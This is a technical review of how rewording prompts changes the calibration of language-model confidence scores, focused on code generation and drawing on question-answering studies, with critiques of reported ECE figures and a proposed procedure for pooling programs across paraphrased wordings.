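Emotional wording lowered ECE for 12 of the 13 models and left it unchanged for the other, but this improvement should not be taken at face value, because ECE fell as a result of the programs getting worse. The last two columns are almost the same, with a correlation of 0.99.

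Using raw sequence probabilities as the confidence measure would explain this. These probabilities are usually close to zero for whole functions, so ECE roughly equals the pass rate and falls with it. Qwen2.5-Coder-7b fits this pattern, with a neutral ECE of 0.818 and a pass rate of 0.820.

Ma and colleagues say only that they calculated ECE from "sample-level probabilities". These could instead be the weights w_i, which average 1/16, or 0.0625, for every prompt, however sure the model is. ECE would then be roughly the pass rate minus 0.0625 for any model that passes often, so it would still largely track the pass rate. The record of the September 2025 version doesn't link to any code that could show which probabilities they used.

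The printed figures suggest that the researchers may have used both raw probabilities and weights averaging 0.0625. The heatmap fits raw probabilities better, because the weights would put Qwen2.5-Coder-7b's neutral ECE nearer 0.76. However, Qwen-1.5b's overall ECE is 0.055, while its highest ECE under any of the nine conditions is 0.029. Combining the conditions can't raise ECE above the highest single value if the scores and buckets stay the same, so the overall figure must come from a different calculation. Weights averaging 0.0625 and a pass rate just under 1% would produce it.

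Under either explanation, the ECE figures provide little information about the scores a developer might use. Qwen2.5-Coder-7b's pass rate fell from 0.82 to roughly 0.57, but nobody has reported whether its mean token probability changed. If it had stayed at, say, 0.95, the ECE of that score would have risen from 0.13 to 0.38.

### Does tense wording miscalibrate Qwen models?

In Ma and colleagues' heatmap, all five Qwen models had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) under anxious, frustrated and stressed prompts than under neutral ones. This doesn't support their claim that tense, negative wording makes the confidence of some models less accurate, particularly in the Qwen family.

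Tense moods also had no special effect. Averaged over the five Qwen models, ECE was 0.255 under the three tense moods and 0.257 under the other five. Qwen2.5-Coder-7b had its highest ECE under the "excited" mood. Ma and colleagues mention further statistical tests but don't report the results, so they may have had other grounds for the claim.

ECE here behaves like a pass rate, so the heatmap is better read as a record of how often the models were correct. Eight of the 13 models had their lowest ECE under "tired" prompts. Those models probably solved the fewest problems on these prompts, although the paper's colour scale marks the results as the best calibrated.

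Qwen-32b's large losses may have a cause other than misunderstanding the task. Its ECE on neutral prompts implies a pass rate of about 30%, far below the 82% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7b, and emotional wording cut that rate to about 4%. Qwen-32b was further trained on the output of a DeepSeek model. Models of this kind often reason at length before they write code, so some outputs may have reached a length limit or left the test software unable to find the program. Counting the outputs that contained no complete function would show whether this happened.

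### Changing the request for confidence

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Open the Oyster*, kept the task wording fixed and changed how they asked the models for their confidence. They measured verbalized confidence, not token probabilities. The six tasks involved predicting what existing code would do, not writing programs. For example, the models had to predict whether a certain line would run, what value a variable would have, or which input would produce a given output. The tasks came from two benchmarks, REval (3,152 questions) and CRUXEval (800 functions). The models were DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three sizes of Qwen3.

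Each model first gave an answer and a confidence percentage in the same reply. In the "reassess" condition, the researchers then told it to imagine that its answer was wrong, think about possible reasons, and give a new percentage. In the "reflective" condition, a new instance of the model, without the first exchange in its context, rated the answer as if somebody else had written it. The answers stayed the same, so any change in calibration came from the confidence figures alone.

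Two of the study's three measures are easy to misread. The study computes ECE as the average of |y_i − c_i| over single answers, which does not measure calibration. If a model is right 70% of the time and its confidence is always 0.7, its true ECE is 0, but this average is 0.42. If its confidence is always 1.0 instead, the average improves to 0.30. The study's Performance Score resembles the skill score but uses the model's average confidence in place of its actual accuracy. GPT-3.5's score of −13.6 on predicting which lines run corresponds to a skill score of only about −0.4.

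The Brier scores, which have neither problem, show no general benefit from either prompt. The reassess prompt lowered the Brier score in 16 of the 36 combinations of model and task, raised it in 18 and left it unchanged in two. The reflective prompt lowered it in 18 and raised it in the other 18.

The reassess prompt helped models that were often wrong and hurt models that were usually right. One can work out average confidence and accuracy from the reported measures for the two clearest cases:

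| Model and task | Accuracy | Average confidence, first request | Average confidence, reassess | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, next line to run | about 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.764 → 0.415 |
| Qwen3-32B, whether a line runs | about 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.046 → 0.256 |

Telling a model to doubt itself lowered its confidence in both cases, whether or not there was reason for doubt. Qwen3-32B's average confidence went from about right to far too low, although all its answers stayed the same.

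This is good evidence that verbalized confidence about code depends on how it is requested. It is weaker evidence about reworded tasks, because an instruction to assume a mistake is much more than a paraphrase. Wang and colleagues used one standard wording for the questions themselves and left the effect of small changes to it for future work.

### Studies that come close

*Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (April 2026) comes closest to a second measurement on generated code. The study altered the task descriptions in 210 hard Python problems and 298 BigCodeBench tasks in seven ways, including typos, synonyms and back-translation, but left the function signatures unchanged. It recorded the entropy at each token and the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, and also ran the tests.

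They used these data to test whether uncertainty early in an output predicts failure, and found that it does so only weakly, with an AUROC of about 0.55 to 0.60. They did not combine the token probabilities into a confidence score for the program or calculate ECE or a Brier score, so the study can't show whether calibration changed.

A trivial edit to a prompt can greatly change a model's output. In one scheduling task, irregular capital letters in the description led Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to simulate the passage of time instead of using a priority queue. Confidence scores for the two programs could therefore differ simply because the code is different.

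The data needed for a calibration test largely exist. For one analysis, the same authors collected 325,120 outputs from a DeepSeek and a Qwen model, covering the original prompts and all seven alterations, with ten outputs per setting. They could compute a score for each program and compare ECE, skill and AUROC across wordings without generating new code. However, only the altered prompts warned the model that the description might contain noise, which would complicate the comparison because any difference in confidence could come from the warning.

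Other recent work also leaves out rewording. In October 2026, Rathnasuriya and Yang grouped earlier studies of uncertainty in code generation into those that test whether scores predict correctness, those that calibrate scores or use them to abstain, and those that use uncertainty to guide generation. None of these groups covers rewording, and neither do their own research questions. The gap extends beyond code. Xia and colleagues noted in January 2026 that researchers had varied prompts when studying verbalized confidence, but had not systematically examined how robust other kinds of confidence score are.

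## What rewording does to calibration in question answering and classification

Researchers have tested rewording more directly on question answering and classification, where an answer is often a single letter or a few words. In most of these tests, paraphrasing the prompt changed confidence scores only slightly, but a prompt that changed the form of the reply could make them badly misleading. Calibration can worsen even when the scores stay steady, because rewording also changes the answers.

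### Steady scores for the same answer

Xia and colleagues compared ten kinds of confidence score on 11 models, using 1,000 test questions from each of four factual question sets. They reworded only the instruction around each question, in ten versions such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question".

Their robustness measure covers only wordings that led to the same answer. For question i, let K_i be the wordings whose answer means the same as the answer to the default wording, with GPT-4o as the judge. If c_im is the confidence score under wording m, then

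robustness = 1 − (1/N) Σ_i SD(c_im for m in K_i),

where SD is the standard deviation and N is the number of questions. A robustness of 0.95 means that a question's score had an average standard deviation of 0.05 across wordings.

Two companion measures, stability and sensitivity, use ten answers sampled under one prompt. Stability applies the same calculation to answers that mean the same thing. Sensitivity measures how much the score changes when the meaning changes. It groups the answers by meaning, then compares the average score difference between the largest and smallest groups with the average difference within the largest group. The table gives ranges across the four sets of questions, with each figure averaged over the models.

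| Score | ECE | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.08–0.40 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.16–0.20 |
| Sequence likelihood after Platt scaling | 0.10–0.28 | 0.99 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Self-judged probability | 0.15–0.35 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.15–0.61 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.03–0.08 |
| Probe that reads only the question | 0.06–0.20 | 0.96–0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

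Sequence likelihood, which combines the answer's token probabilities, was fairly robust to rewording. Platt scaling seems to have made it more so, mostly by squeezing the scores into a narrower range. When asked to name the element with the symbol Ti, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave the same answer under all ten wordings. Its sequence likelihood ranged from 0.79 to 1.00, while the scaled score ranged only from 0.68 to 0.73. Platt scaling keeps scores in the same order, so a developer who scaled the acceptance threshold in the same way would accept and reject the same answers as before.

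Squeezing also explains how a score can be robust to changes in the prompt yet insensitive to differences between answers. The extreme case is the probe in the last row, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state at the end of the question. That state comes before the answer, so the probe gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same score, much like the difficulty-only estimator in the same paper's simulation.

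Sequence likelihood depends on the answer, but its sensitivity has little to do with correctness. When asked which type of lens is thicker at the edges, Llama-70B sometimes answered "Convex", which is wrong, and sometimes "Concave lens" or "Concave". "Convex" and "Concave lens" both scored 0.59, while "Concave" scored 0.82. Across all questions, average sensitivity was 0.200 when one answer group was right and the other wrong, and 0.183 when both were right or both wrong. The gap was larger for self-judged probability, at 0.347 against 0.231.

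### When the answer changes

The robustness measure leaves out wordings that changed the answer. On average, this filter kept 88% of prompts for TriviaQA and 86% for SciQ, but only 70% for Natural Questions and 64% for PopQA. The prompts it removed are the ones where rewording could have turned a right answer into a wrong one.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, give an idea of how often rewording a question changes a model's result. They paraphrased factual questions and maths problems, checked that the meaning was the same, and tested 13 models with deterministic decoding. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points, but GPT-4.1 gave conflicting results across the paraphrases of 15% of the school-level maths problems, and the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, did so for 48%. The team also tested Qwen3-1.7B on TruthfulQA, a set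 of questions that invite common misconceptions. Using the majority result over all wordings instead of the result for the original wording left accuracy exactly the same, but changed the result (correct, incorrect or not attempted) for 23% of the questions.

Faghih and colleagues did not measure confidence, but their results show how calibration can worsen while confidence stays steady. Suppose rewording 100 questions leaves a model's confidence score for each one unchanged, but turns ten right answers wrong and five wrong answers right. If the model was overconfident throughout, ECE rises by 0.05, although robustness is a perfect 1. If equal numbers of answers had changed in each direction at each confidence level, calibration would have stayed the same.

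A robustness figure therefore can't replace a calibration test. Sequence likelihood was about equally robust on all four question sets, but its ECE ranged from 0.08 to 0.40. Across all scores and models Xia and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between robustness and ECE was only −0.10.

### When accuracy stays the same

Calibration can also change when confidence scores change but accuracy doesn't. *I-CALM* (2026), a paper about prompting models to withhold doubtful answers, includes a direct test of this with GPT-4o mini. The model answered academic multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, each with up to ten options, under five wordings of the instructions in each subject. The confidence score was the probability it assigned to the letter it chose.

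Little changed in Biology, where the error rate stayed between 0.188 and 0.199 and ECE between 0.136 and 0.151. In Law, the error rate was even steadier, but the scores varied.

| Wording, Law questions | Error rate | Brier score | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.612 | 0.553 | 0.255 |
| 2 | 0.610 | 0.559 | 0.231 |
| 3 | 0.610 | 0.449 | 0.407 |
| 4 | 0.609 | 0.572 | 0.246 |
| 5 | 0.610 | 0.551 | 0.236 |

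Wording 3 had by far the worst ECE but by far the best Brier score, and the Brier scores are more believable. With 61% of answers wrong, a Brier score of 0.55 requires very high confidence in wrong answers. If every answer had the same confidence, it would have to be about 0.95, giving an ECE of about 0.56. Even the most favourable mix of confidence scores would give an ECE above 0.3, so the reported values of 0.23 to 0.26 can't come from the same confidence scores as the Brier column. The ECE calculation may have left out some scores, such as those that rounded to exactly 1.

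By the same rough calculation, a Brier score of 0.449 corresponds to a typical confidence of 0.85. So one of the five wordings seems to have made the model noticeably less overconfident without changing how often it was wrong. The printed intervals for Law are probably about three times too narrow, because they appear to treat ten repeated calls per question as independent, but a difference of 0.10 would still exceed the sampling error after correcting for this.

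Rewording does not always make much difference. On PopQA's 14,267 factual questions, which the model answered in its own words, the geometric mean of the token probabilities had a Brier score of about 0.33 to 0.35 under every wording.

### Which probability to read

A reworded prompt can also appear to ruin calibration because the researcher reads the probability incorrectly. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) audited small open models on three text-classification benchmarks and two multiple-choice exams. They used 500 examples for each combination of model, benchmark and prompt, and their main analyses covered ten instruction-tuned models. Each benchmark had five prompt variants: a plainly worded instruction, one with its parts reordered, one with three solved examples, one requesting a different output format, and one with no explicit instruction.

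They compared two ways of reading confidence from the first token of the reply. The raw score is the probability of the chosen label, P(l*). The normalised score divides it by the total probability of all valid labels:

P(l*) / Σ_l P(l)

Suppose a model gives the letter B a probability of 0.10, the other answer letters a combined 0.01, and the remaining 0.89 to words such as "Let" that would begin an explanation. B's raw score is 0.10, and its score normalised over the answer letters is 0.91.

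For five of the models, switching between raw and normalised scores changed ECE by 0.149 on average over 125 combinations. In the most extreme case, a Mistral model classifying film reviews, the same answers to the same prompt had an ECE of 0.891 with raw scores, close to the maximum of 1, and 0.066 with normalised ones, which is quite good calibration. The raw probabilities must have been close to zero although the labels were usually right.

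The shift averaged 0.247 with solved examples, 0.085 with reordered instructions, and 0.135 with the plainly worded instruction. A few large shifts raised that last average; the median was 0.028. A raw score can therefore make one wording look worse than another just because the model is more likely to start with an explanation. Karmakar and Chatterjee's paper shows how much the definition matters, but not which wordings worsened calibration, because it doesn't list the ECE for each variant. They released the raw results for each variant with their code.

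The correctness labels can fail in the same way. With a prompt for step-by-step reasoning on ARC-Challenge, one of the exams, measured average accuracy fell from 0.796 to 0.142 because the scoring program read only the first character of each reply. Searching the same replies for the final answer raised it to 0.755, and having the model add a final letter raised it to 0.808.

Some of the differences in accuracy between the other four variants are suspicious too. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the best and worst accuracy on the film reviews were 0.916 apart, so the worst was at most 0.084. That is far below what random guessing would give on a task with two possible labels. The model had probably written replies that the program couldn't read.

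Verbalized confidence had a similar problem. Mistral was asked the same follow-up question after every wording of the film-review task, but only 0.2% of its replies contained a readable confidence figure after one wording, compared with 94% to 99% after three others.

### Keeping an old threshold

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested whether a confidence threshold chosen under one wording still works under another, using Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge. The model answered only when its normalised confidence cleared the threshold. The researchers chose the lowest threshold that let them be 95% sure that at most 10% of the answers given would be wrong. Setting this threshold requires at least 29 labelled examples that the model answers, even if every answer is correct.

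| Prompt in use | Prompt used to set the threshold | Wrong among questions answered | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Default | 7.3% | 86.9% |
| Formal wording | Default | 7.8% | 90.0% |
| Reasoning | Default | 20.3% | 67.4% |
| Reasoning | Reasoning | 6.7% | 36.0% |

The formal wording made almost no difference. With the reasoning prompt, the old threshold let through twice as many errors as the limit allowed. The model answered fewer questions than before, yet wrong answers rose from about 6% to 14% of all questions. Resetting the threshold brought errors back within the limit, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions.

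Salem and colleagues attribute the failure to reasoning prompts spreading the model's probability more widely. That explains why the model answered fewer questions, but lower confidence alone would make a fixed threshold safer. The answers that still cleared the threshold must have been wrong more often than equally confident answers under the default prompt. One possible reason is that the scores came from the option letters just as the model was about to start reasoning, as in the audit. The comparison doesn't give the model's overall accuracy under each prompt, so it can't show how much of the damage came from worse answers.

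Paraphrasing the questions themselves also did limited harm in a related test. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, 2026) used a threshold to select a set of plausible options for each multiple-choice question, aiming for the set to include the right answer 90% of the time. They set the threshold on original questions and applied it to paraphrased ones. With raw probabilities, coverage (the share of sets that included the right answer) fell from 89.0% to 86.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 91.0% to 88.7% for Phi-3-small. For Qwen3-8B, it changed by less than 2 points on each of five benchmarks. Xin and colleagues also developed a score that pools several paraphrases, a method related to that of *Mapping from Meaning* (2025).

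Setting the threshold on paraphrased questions brought Llama's coverage back to 88.9%, but the average set grew from 2.63 to 2.95 options. These results are only partly reassuring, because a set can contain the right option even when the model's top choice is wrong. Rewording could have a larger effect for someone who accepts only the top choice.

### What may carry over to code

None of these experiments included code generation, so what follows is inference. The threshold test applies most directly to code, since it needs only a score and a label for each output. Many code models would fail it even with the original prompts. Among the 10% of CodeLlama's MBPP+ programs with the highest mean token probability, about a third failed their tests, so a 10% risk limit would probably exclude almost all programs.

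Changes in the answer probably matter at least as much for code as for question answering. In ReCode, about as many problems went from solved to failed as from failed to solved. This resembles the pattern in question answering, where the average changes little even though many individual results flip. A program also has more places where a new wording can cause a mistake.

These robustness figures don't carry over to code, because their meaning depends on how widely the scores are spread. Short answers can score almost anywhere between 0 and 1, but CodeLlama's mean token probabilities on HumanEval+ had a standard deviation of only 0.01. Rewording could completely change how those programs rank by confidence and still leave robustness at about 0.99. Sequence probability would also look robust, but only because it is close to zero for nearly every whole function. A study of code should therefore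 compare how much scores change between wordings with how much they vary between programs.

Keeping only wordings that gave the same answer would also be difficult. Models often write a different program each time, even for an unchanged prompt, so requiring identical text would discard most of the data. Requiring identical behaviour on the tests would keep more, but every program kept for a given problem would then have the same label. Rescoring one fixed program under each wording avoids the need for this filtering.

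Confidence can't be normalised over the valid answers in code generation either, because nobody can list all the correct programs. But the problem that this normalisation corrects should matter less for scores averaged over a whole program.

When code is graded by running tests, no language model has to judge whether two answers agree, but the test software still has to extract the program from the reply. If one wording of the prompt leads the model to put an explanation before its code, or to split the code into two blocks, the software could count a correct program as a failure, as happened with correct answer letters on ARC-Challenge.

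## Combining several wordings to get a better confidence score

A developer can have the model answer several wordings of the same request and treat disagreement as a sign of doubt, instead of resetting a threshold for each prompt template. If a task has one correct result and two equivalent prompts lead to different results, at least one result is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the model can make the same mistake under every wording. Researchers have developed this idea mostly for question answering, but much of it also applies to code, where a developer can run the programs to see whether they agree.

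### Pooling the answers to paraphrased questions

*Mapping from Meaning* has a simple procedure for factual questions. It paraphrases a question, samples a few answers to each wording, and measures how much the pooled answers vary. To measure this, it converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and adds up the variances of those numbers. The total splits into two parts:

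total variance = variance due to wording + variance due to sampling

The sampling part is the average variance among answers to the same wording. The wording part is the variance between the average answers to different wordings.

The table gives the AUROC of the total variance as a predictor of wrong answers. Each question had 12 answers in both columns.

| Model and questions | One wording | Six wordings |
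|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 0.692 | 0.720 |
| Llama 2 Chat, TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Llama 2 Chat, Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 |
| Llama 2 Base, TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama 2 Base, Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 |

Combining several wordings helped the two post-trained models but hardly changed the results for the base model. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, one answer to each of six wordings gave an AUROC of 0.849, slightly better than 12 answers to one wording. The paper describes these results as calibration, but AUROC measures only how well confidence scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

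The paper also concludes that the chat model is more sensitive to wording than the base model, but this conclusion is less certain because the chat model may just repeat the same answer more often. With two wordings of each TriviaQA question, the wording part averaged 38% of the total for the chat model and 34% for the base model. But the formula adds small constants to avoid dividing by zero, which set the wording part to 50% when all 12 answers to a question are identical. If that happened for 64% of the chat model's questions and 52% of the base model's, the averages would be about 38% and 34% even if wording had no effect.

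### Testing an answer with distractors

Jawad and Caragea (2026), in *CaliDist*, test how easily misleading text changes a model's answer. The model first chooses a label for a text, with confidence p. They then add a distractor for each label it didn't choose, such as a claim that Wikipedia gives that label as the answer. If p′_j is the model's confidence in its new choice after distractor j, and there are k distractors, they calculate

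μ = (1/k) × (sum of p′_j over the distractors that changed the label)

δ = |p − average of p′_j|

λ = (1 − μ) / δ,

with a tiny constant added to δ to avoid dividing by zero. They rescale λ to run from 0 to 10 and multiply the original confidence by

1 / (1 + e^(−β(λ − α))),

where α and β come from 200 labelled examples. This factor is always below 1, so the method can only lower confidence.

Suppose p is 0.9, one distractor leaves the label unchanged with a confidence of 0.8, and another changes it with a confidence of 0.6. Then μ is 0.3, δ is 0.2 and λ is 3.5 before rescaling. If neither distractor changed the label and the confidences were 0.9 and 0.8, λ would be 20. One flaw in the formula is that λ would be enormous even if both distractors changed the label, as long as confidence stayed at 0.9, because δ would then be zero.

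On seven classification benchmarks, the method lowered average ECE from 23% to 7%. Much of this improvement seems to come from lowering scores that were too high overall. On a benchmark of scientific sentence pairs, Qwen3-8B's confidence was almost always near 100%, but its accuracy was only about 61%. One version of the method lowered its ECE from 0.386 to 0.021 and its Brier score to 0.228. Assigning every answer a confidence of 0.61 would have produced a Brier score of 0.237, so the method's skill score relative to that baseline was only about 0.04. The distractors added some information, because AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.68 on that benchmark and by 0.08 to 0.10 on three others.

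Jawad and Caragea also report a lower ECE than SPUQ, an earlier method that varies the wording and the sampling temperature. Their method also learned from labelled examples of each task, so this result doesn't show that distractors work better than paraphrases. Distractors would be hard to use for code generation because there is no fixed list of wrong programs to suggest, and a false claim about what a function should return changes the task.

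### Why averaging the scores may not help

A simpler way to combine wordings is to average their confidence scores. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) describes this approach for models that answer questions about images. The model answers each wording separately, and the final score is the average of the answers' length-corrected likelihoods.

Xin and colleagues found that averaging can make results worse. Their method trains a small classifier on the model's internal state, using original questions and up to six paraphrases of each, and averages the classifier's predictions over several wordings. It then uses a threshold chosen from labelled examples to select a set of candidate answers, called a conformal prediction set. These sets contain the correct answer at least a chosen share of the time if new questions resemble the labelled examples. The table compares this method with using Qwen3-8B's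 raw probabilities on five benchmarks. "Set change" is the average number of candidate answers that appear in the set for a question or the set for its reworded version, but not in both.

| Score | Coverage (target 90%) | Set size | Set change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probabilities, one wording | 91.4% | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Raw probabilities, averaged over six wordings | 86.1% | 2.04 | 0.58 |
| Trained classifier, one wording | 90.0% | 1.36 | 0.20 |
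| Trained classifier, averaged over six wordings | 89.8% | 1.33 | 0.17 |

Averaging the raw probabilities made the prediction sets change more and lowered coverage below the target. Averaging helped modestly, and only with the trained classifier. A classifier trained without any paraphrases had already reduced the set size to 1.37, so most of the improvement came from training on labelled questions. The guarantee for reworded questions requires that paraphrasing a paraphrase gives the same range of wordings as paraphrasing the original. This may not hold if the meaning drifts a little each time.

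Averaging mean token probabilities over several wordings looks even less promising for code, because these probabilities are close to 0.95 for most programs, right or wrong, and each wording's score is for a different program. Rakasi and colleagues designed a more elaborate method for HumanEval, which fits a logistic curve to predict failure from the average and variance of token entropy across programs written under several equivalent system prompts. Each prompt yields only one program, sampled at a temperature of 0.9, so the variance mixes the effects of wording and sampling.

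### Adapting the procedure to programs

Programs can be compared by what they do, so there is no need to convert them into numbers representing their meaning. A procedure for code could work as follows:

1. Have the model paraphrase the task description, leaving the function signature and examples unchanged, and discard any paraphrase that changes the task.
2. Generate the same number of programs from each wording.
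3. Have the model write a set of inputs, without expected outputs, and add boundary cases such as zero or an empty list.
4. Run every program on every input, and group the programs that give the same result each time.
5. Return a program from the largest group, with that group's share of all the programs as its confidence score.

*Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) calls a program's list of results its execution signature. If the program crashes, the type of error counts as a result. Ren and colleagues don't count two timeouts as agreement, because one program may be stuck in a loop while the other is slow.

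Grouping keeps a model's confidence from being diluted when it splits its probability among equally good programs, since they all end up in the same group. After grouping, token probabilities add almost nothing. For Qwen3-8B, Wei and colleagues found a correlation between entropy and correctness of −0.6735 when they weighted groups by token probability and −0.6738 when they only counted programs.

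The inputs have to be varied enough to distinguish programs that behave differently. If two programs differ on a share d of possible inputs, the chance that m random inputs all miss the difference is (1 − d)^m. If they differ on 5% of inputs, this chance is 36% with 20 random inputs and 0.6% with 100. Boundary cases help because many bugs affect only unusual inputs.

The share of sampled programs in the largest group estimates how often the model produces that group's behaviour, not how likely that behaviour is to be correct. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri and Amarasinghe, 2025) used this share as a confidence score without varying the prompt. On LiveCodeBench, it found no errors above a score of 0.57, so scores just above that were much too low as estimates of correctness. A developer would still need to fit a correction,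 such as a Platt curve, on tasks with known test results.

### A worked example

Suppose the task is to remove every number that occurs more than once in a list. For [1, 2, 2, 3], a correct program returns [1, 3] (behaviour A). A program based on a misreading of the task keeps one copy of each number and returns [1, 2, 3] (behaviour B). The model writes three programs for each of four wordings of the task.

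| Case | Programs from the four wordings | Share in largest group | Part due to sampling | Part due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional mistakes | AAB, AAB, AAB, AAA | 0.75 | 0.333 | 0.042 |
| One misleading wording | AAA, AAA, AAA, BBB | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Shared mistake | BBB, BBB, BBB, BBB | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns adapt the split in *Mapping from Meaning*. In the first two cases, two programs drawn at random from the pool, with replacement, behave differently with probability 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375. The sampling part is the average of this probability within each wording, and the wording part is the pooled probability minus that average. The wording part of 0.042 in the first case is no more than chance would produce with three programs per wording.

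In the second case, a developer who used only the fourth wording would get a wrong program with a confidence of 1. Pooling the wordings gives that program a score of 0.25 and returns a correct one instead. The score has to be for the program that the developer receives. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) defines a program's score as the share of all samples that behave like it.

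The third case has the highest score but the wrong program, and more sampling is unlikely to reveal the problem. *Functional Entropy* (2026) points out that confidence is always highest when every program falls into one group, even if the code is wrong. *ExeCRE* (2026), a method for estimating which programs are reliable, therefore allows for the possibility that the minority is right.

Ren and colleagues describe one such shared mistake on a HumanEval task to return the even digits between two numbers. DeepSeek-Coder's programs consistently returned even integers instead, including numbers such as 10 and 12, and agreed almost perfectly. A paraphrase such as "single-digit even numbers" might have prevented this. But if the same model also writes the paraphrases, it could put "even integers" into every new prompt and make the wrong answer look more certain.

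Using a second model may be a better way to reduce shared mistakes. Wei and colleagues found that at least five of six programs shared the same mistake in 49% of the cases they checked for Qwen3-8B and 31% for GLM4-9B. The figure fell to 6% when each model wrote three of the six. Part of that drop is automatic, because any group of five must then include programs from both models, but it still means that the two models seldom made the same mistake. Nobody seems to have measured this for one model given several wordings.

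### Which steps researchers have tested on code

Wang and Zhu (2024) ran the closest test in *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing*. They had GPT-4 paraphrase HumanEval descriptions, generated one program from each wording, and ran the programs on 20 shared inputs. They flagged the program from the original prompt as wrong if more than half of the others behaved differently.

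With five paraphrases, this caught 18 of GPT-4's 24 wrong programs and wrongly flagged 12 of its 140 correct ones. Of the 134 unflagged programs, 95.5% were correct, compared with 85.4% of all 164. Running the original prompt five more times caught 14 of the 24 wrong programs but had a slightly lower false-alarm rate. The difference of four programs could be chance, since the p-value would be 0.125 even if paraphrasing caught every error that repetition did.

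Using seven paraphrases instead of five caught no more errors but raised the false-alarm rate from 8.6% to 11.4%. Wang and Zhu suggest that a larger set may include more paraphrases that change the original meaning. One of their examples shows such a change, although they attribute the false alarm to the paraphrases being too similar to one another. The original task was to remove all elements that occur more than once, as in the example above. The paraphrases asked the model to eliminate repeating or duplicate integers, which can easily mean keeping one copy of each. Programs that follow this reading agree with one another and outvote a correct program.

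Wang and Zhu's method gives a yes-or-no warning, not a graded score. The evidence for graded scores comes from programs written without rewording the prompt. Ravuri and Amarasinghe pooled programs from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku on LiveCodeBench, leaving out tasks with several valid outputs. With a threshold that allowed 2% errors, they could answer 36.8% of the tasks. They chose the threshold on the same tasks, so the error rate could be higher on new ones. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* includes a stricter test, which set thresholds on MBPP and applied them to HumanEval. The error rate mostly stayed within the chosen limit.

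Using the pooled share across wordings as a calibrated score is therefore an extrapolation, and so is separating the effects of wording and sampling for code. A researcher could test both by comparing 12 programs from one wording with 12 from several, and reporting ECE and skill as well as AUROC. They could also start the procedure from a reworded prompt to check whether the score depends less on the user's phrasing.

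### What it costs compared with running tests

Generating programs takes much longer than running them. When Ren and colleagues generated 100 programs and ran them on 20 inputs, writing the programs took 93% of the time, writing the inputs took 7%, and running the code took about 0.1%. Generating fewer programs saves time but makes their score less informative. Its AUROC for predicting whether the model could solve a task at all was 0.635 with five programs, 0.765 with 25 and 0.782 with 100.

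The table counts model calls for one task, assuming that each paraphrase takes one call and that a single call produces all the tests or inputs.

| Method | Model calls |
|---|---|
| Write one program and run existing tests | 1 |
| Write one program and ten tests for it | 2 |
| Write 12 programs from one wording and compare them | 13 |
| Write 12 programs from four wordings and compare them | 16 |

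If a developer is already comparing 12 programs, using four wordings adds only three calls. But if reliable tests exist, running more of them needs no further calls and measures correctness more directly. Without such tests, the model can write some, and *Code Is More Than Text* notes that this takes much less compute than comparing many programs. However, the model may misread the task in the same way when writing the tests as it did when writing the program.

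Comparing programs can also reduce the work of writing tests by hand. If two groups of programs return different outputs for [1, 2, 2, 3], the developer only has to say which output is right. This doesn't help when all the programs share a mistake, because their outputs agree. Ravuri and Amarasinghe found four HumanEval tasks where the model was confidently wrong. They fixed all four by adding one sentence to each description, with clarifying information that a faithful paraphrase could not have added.
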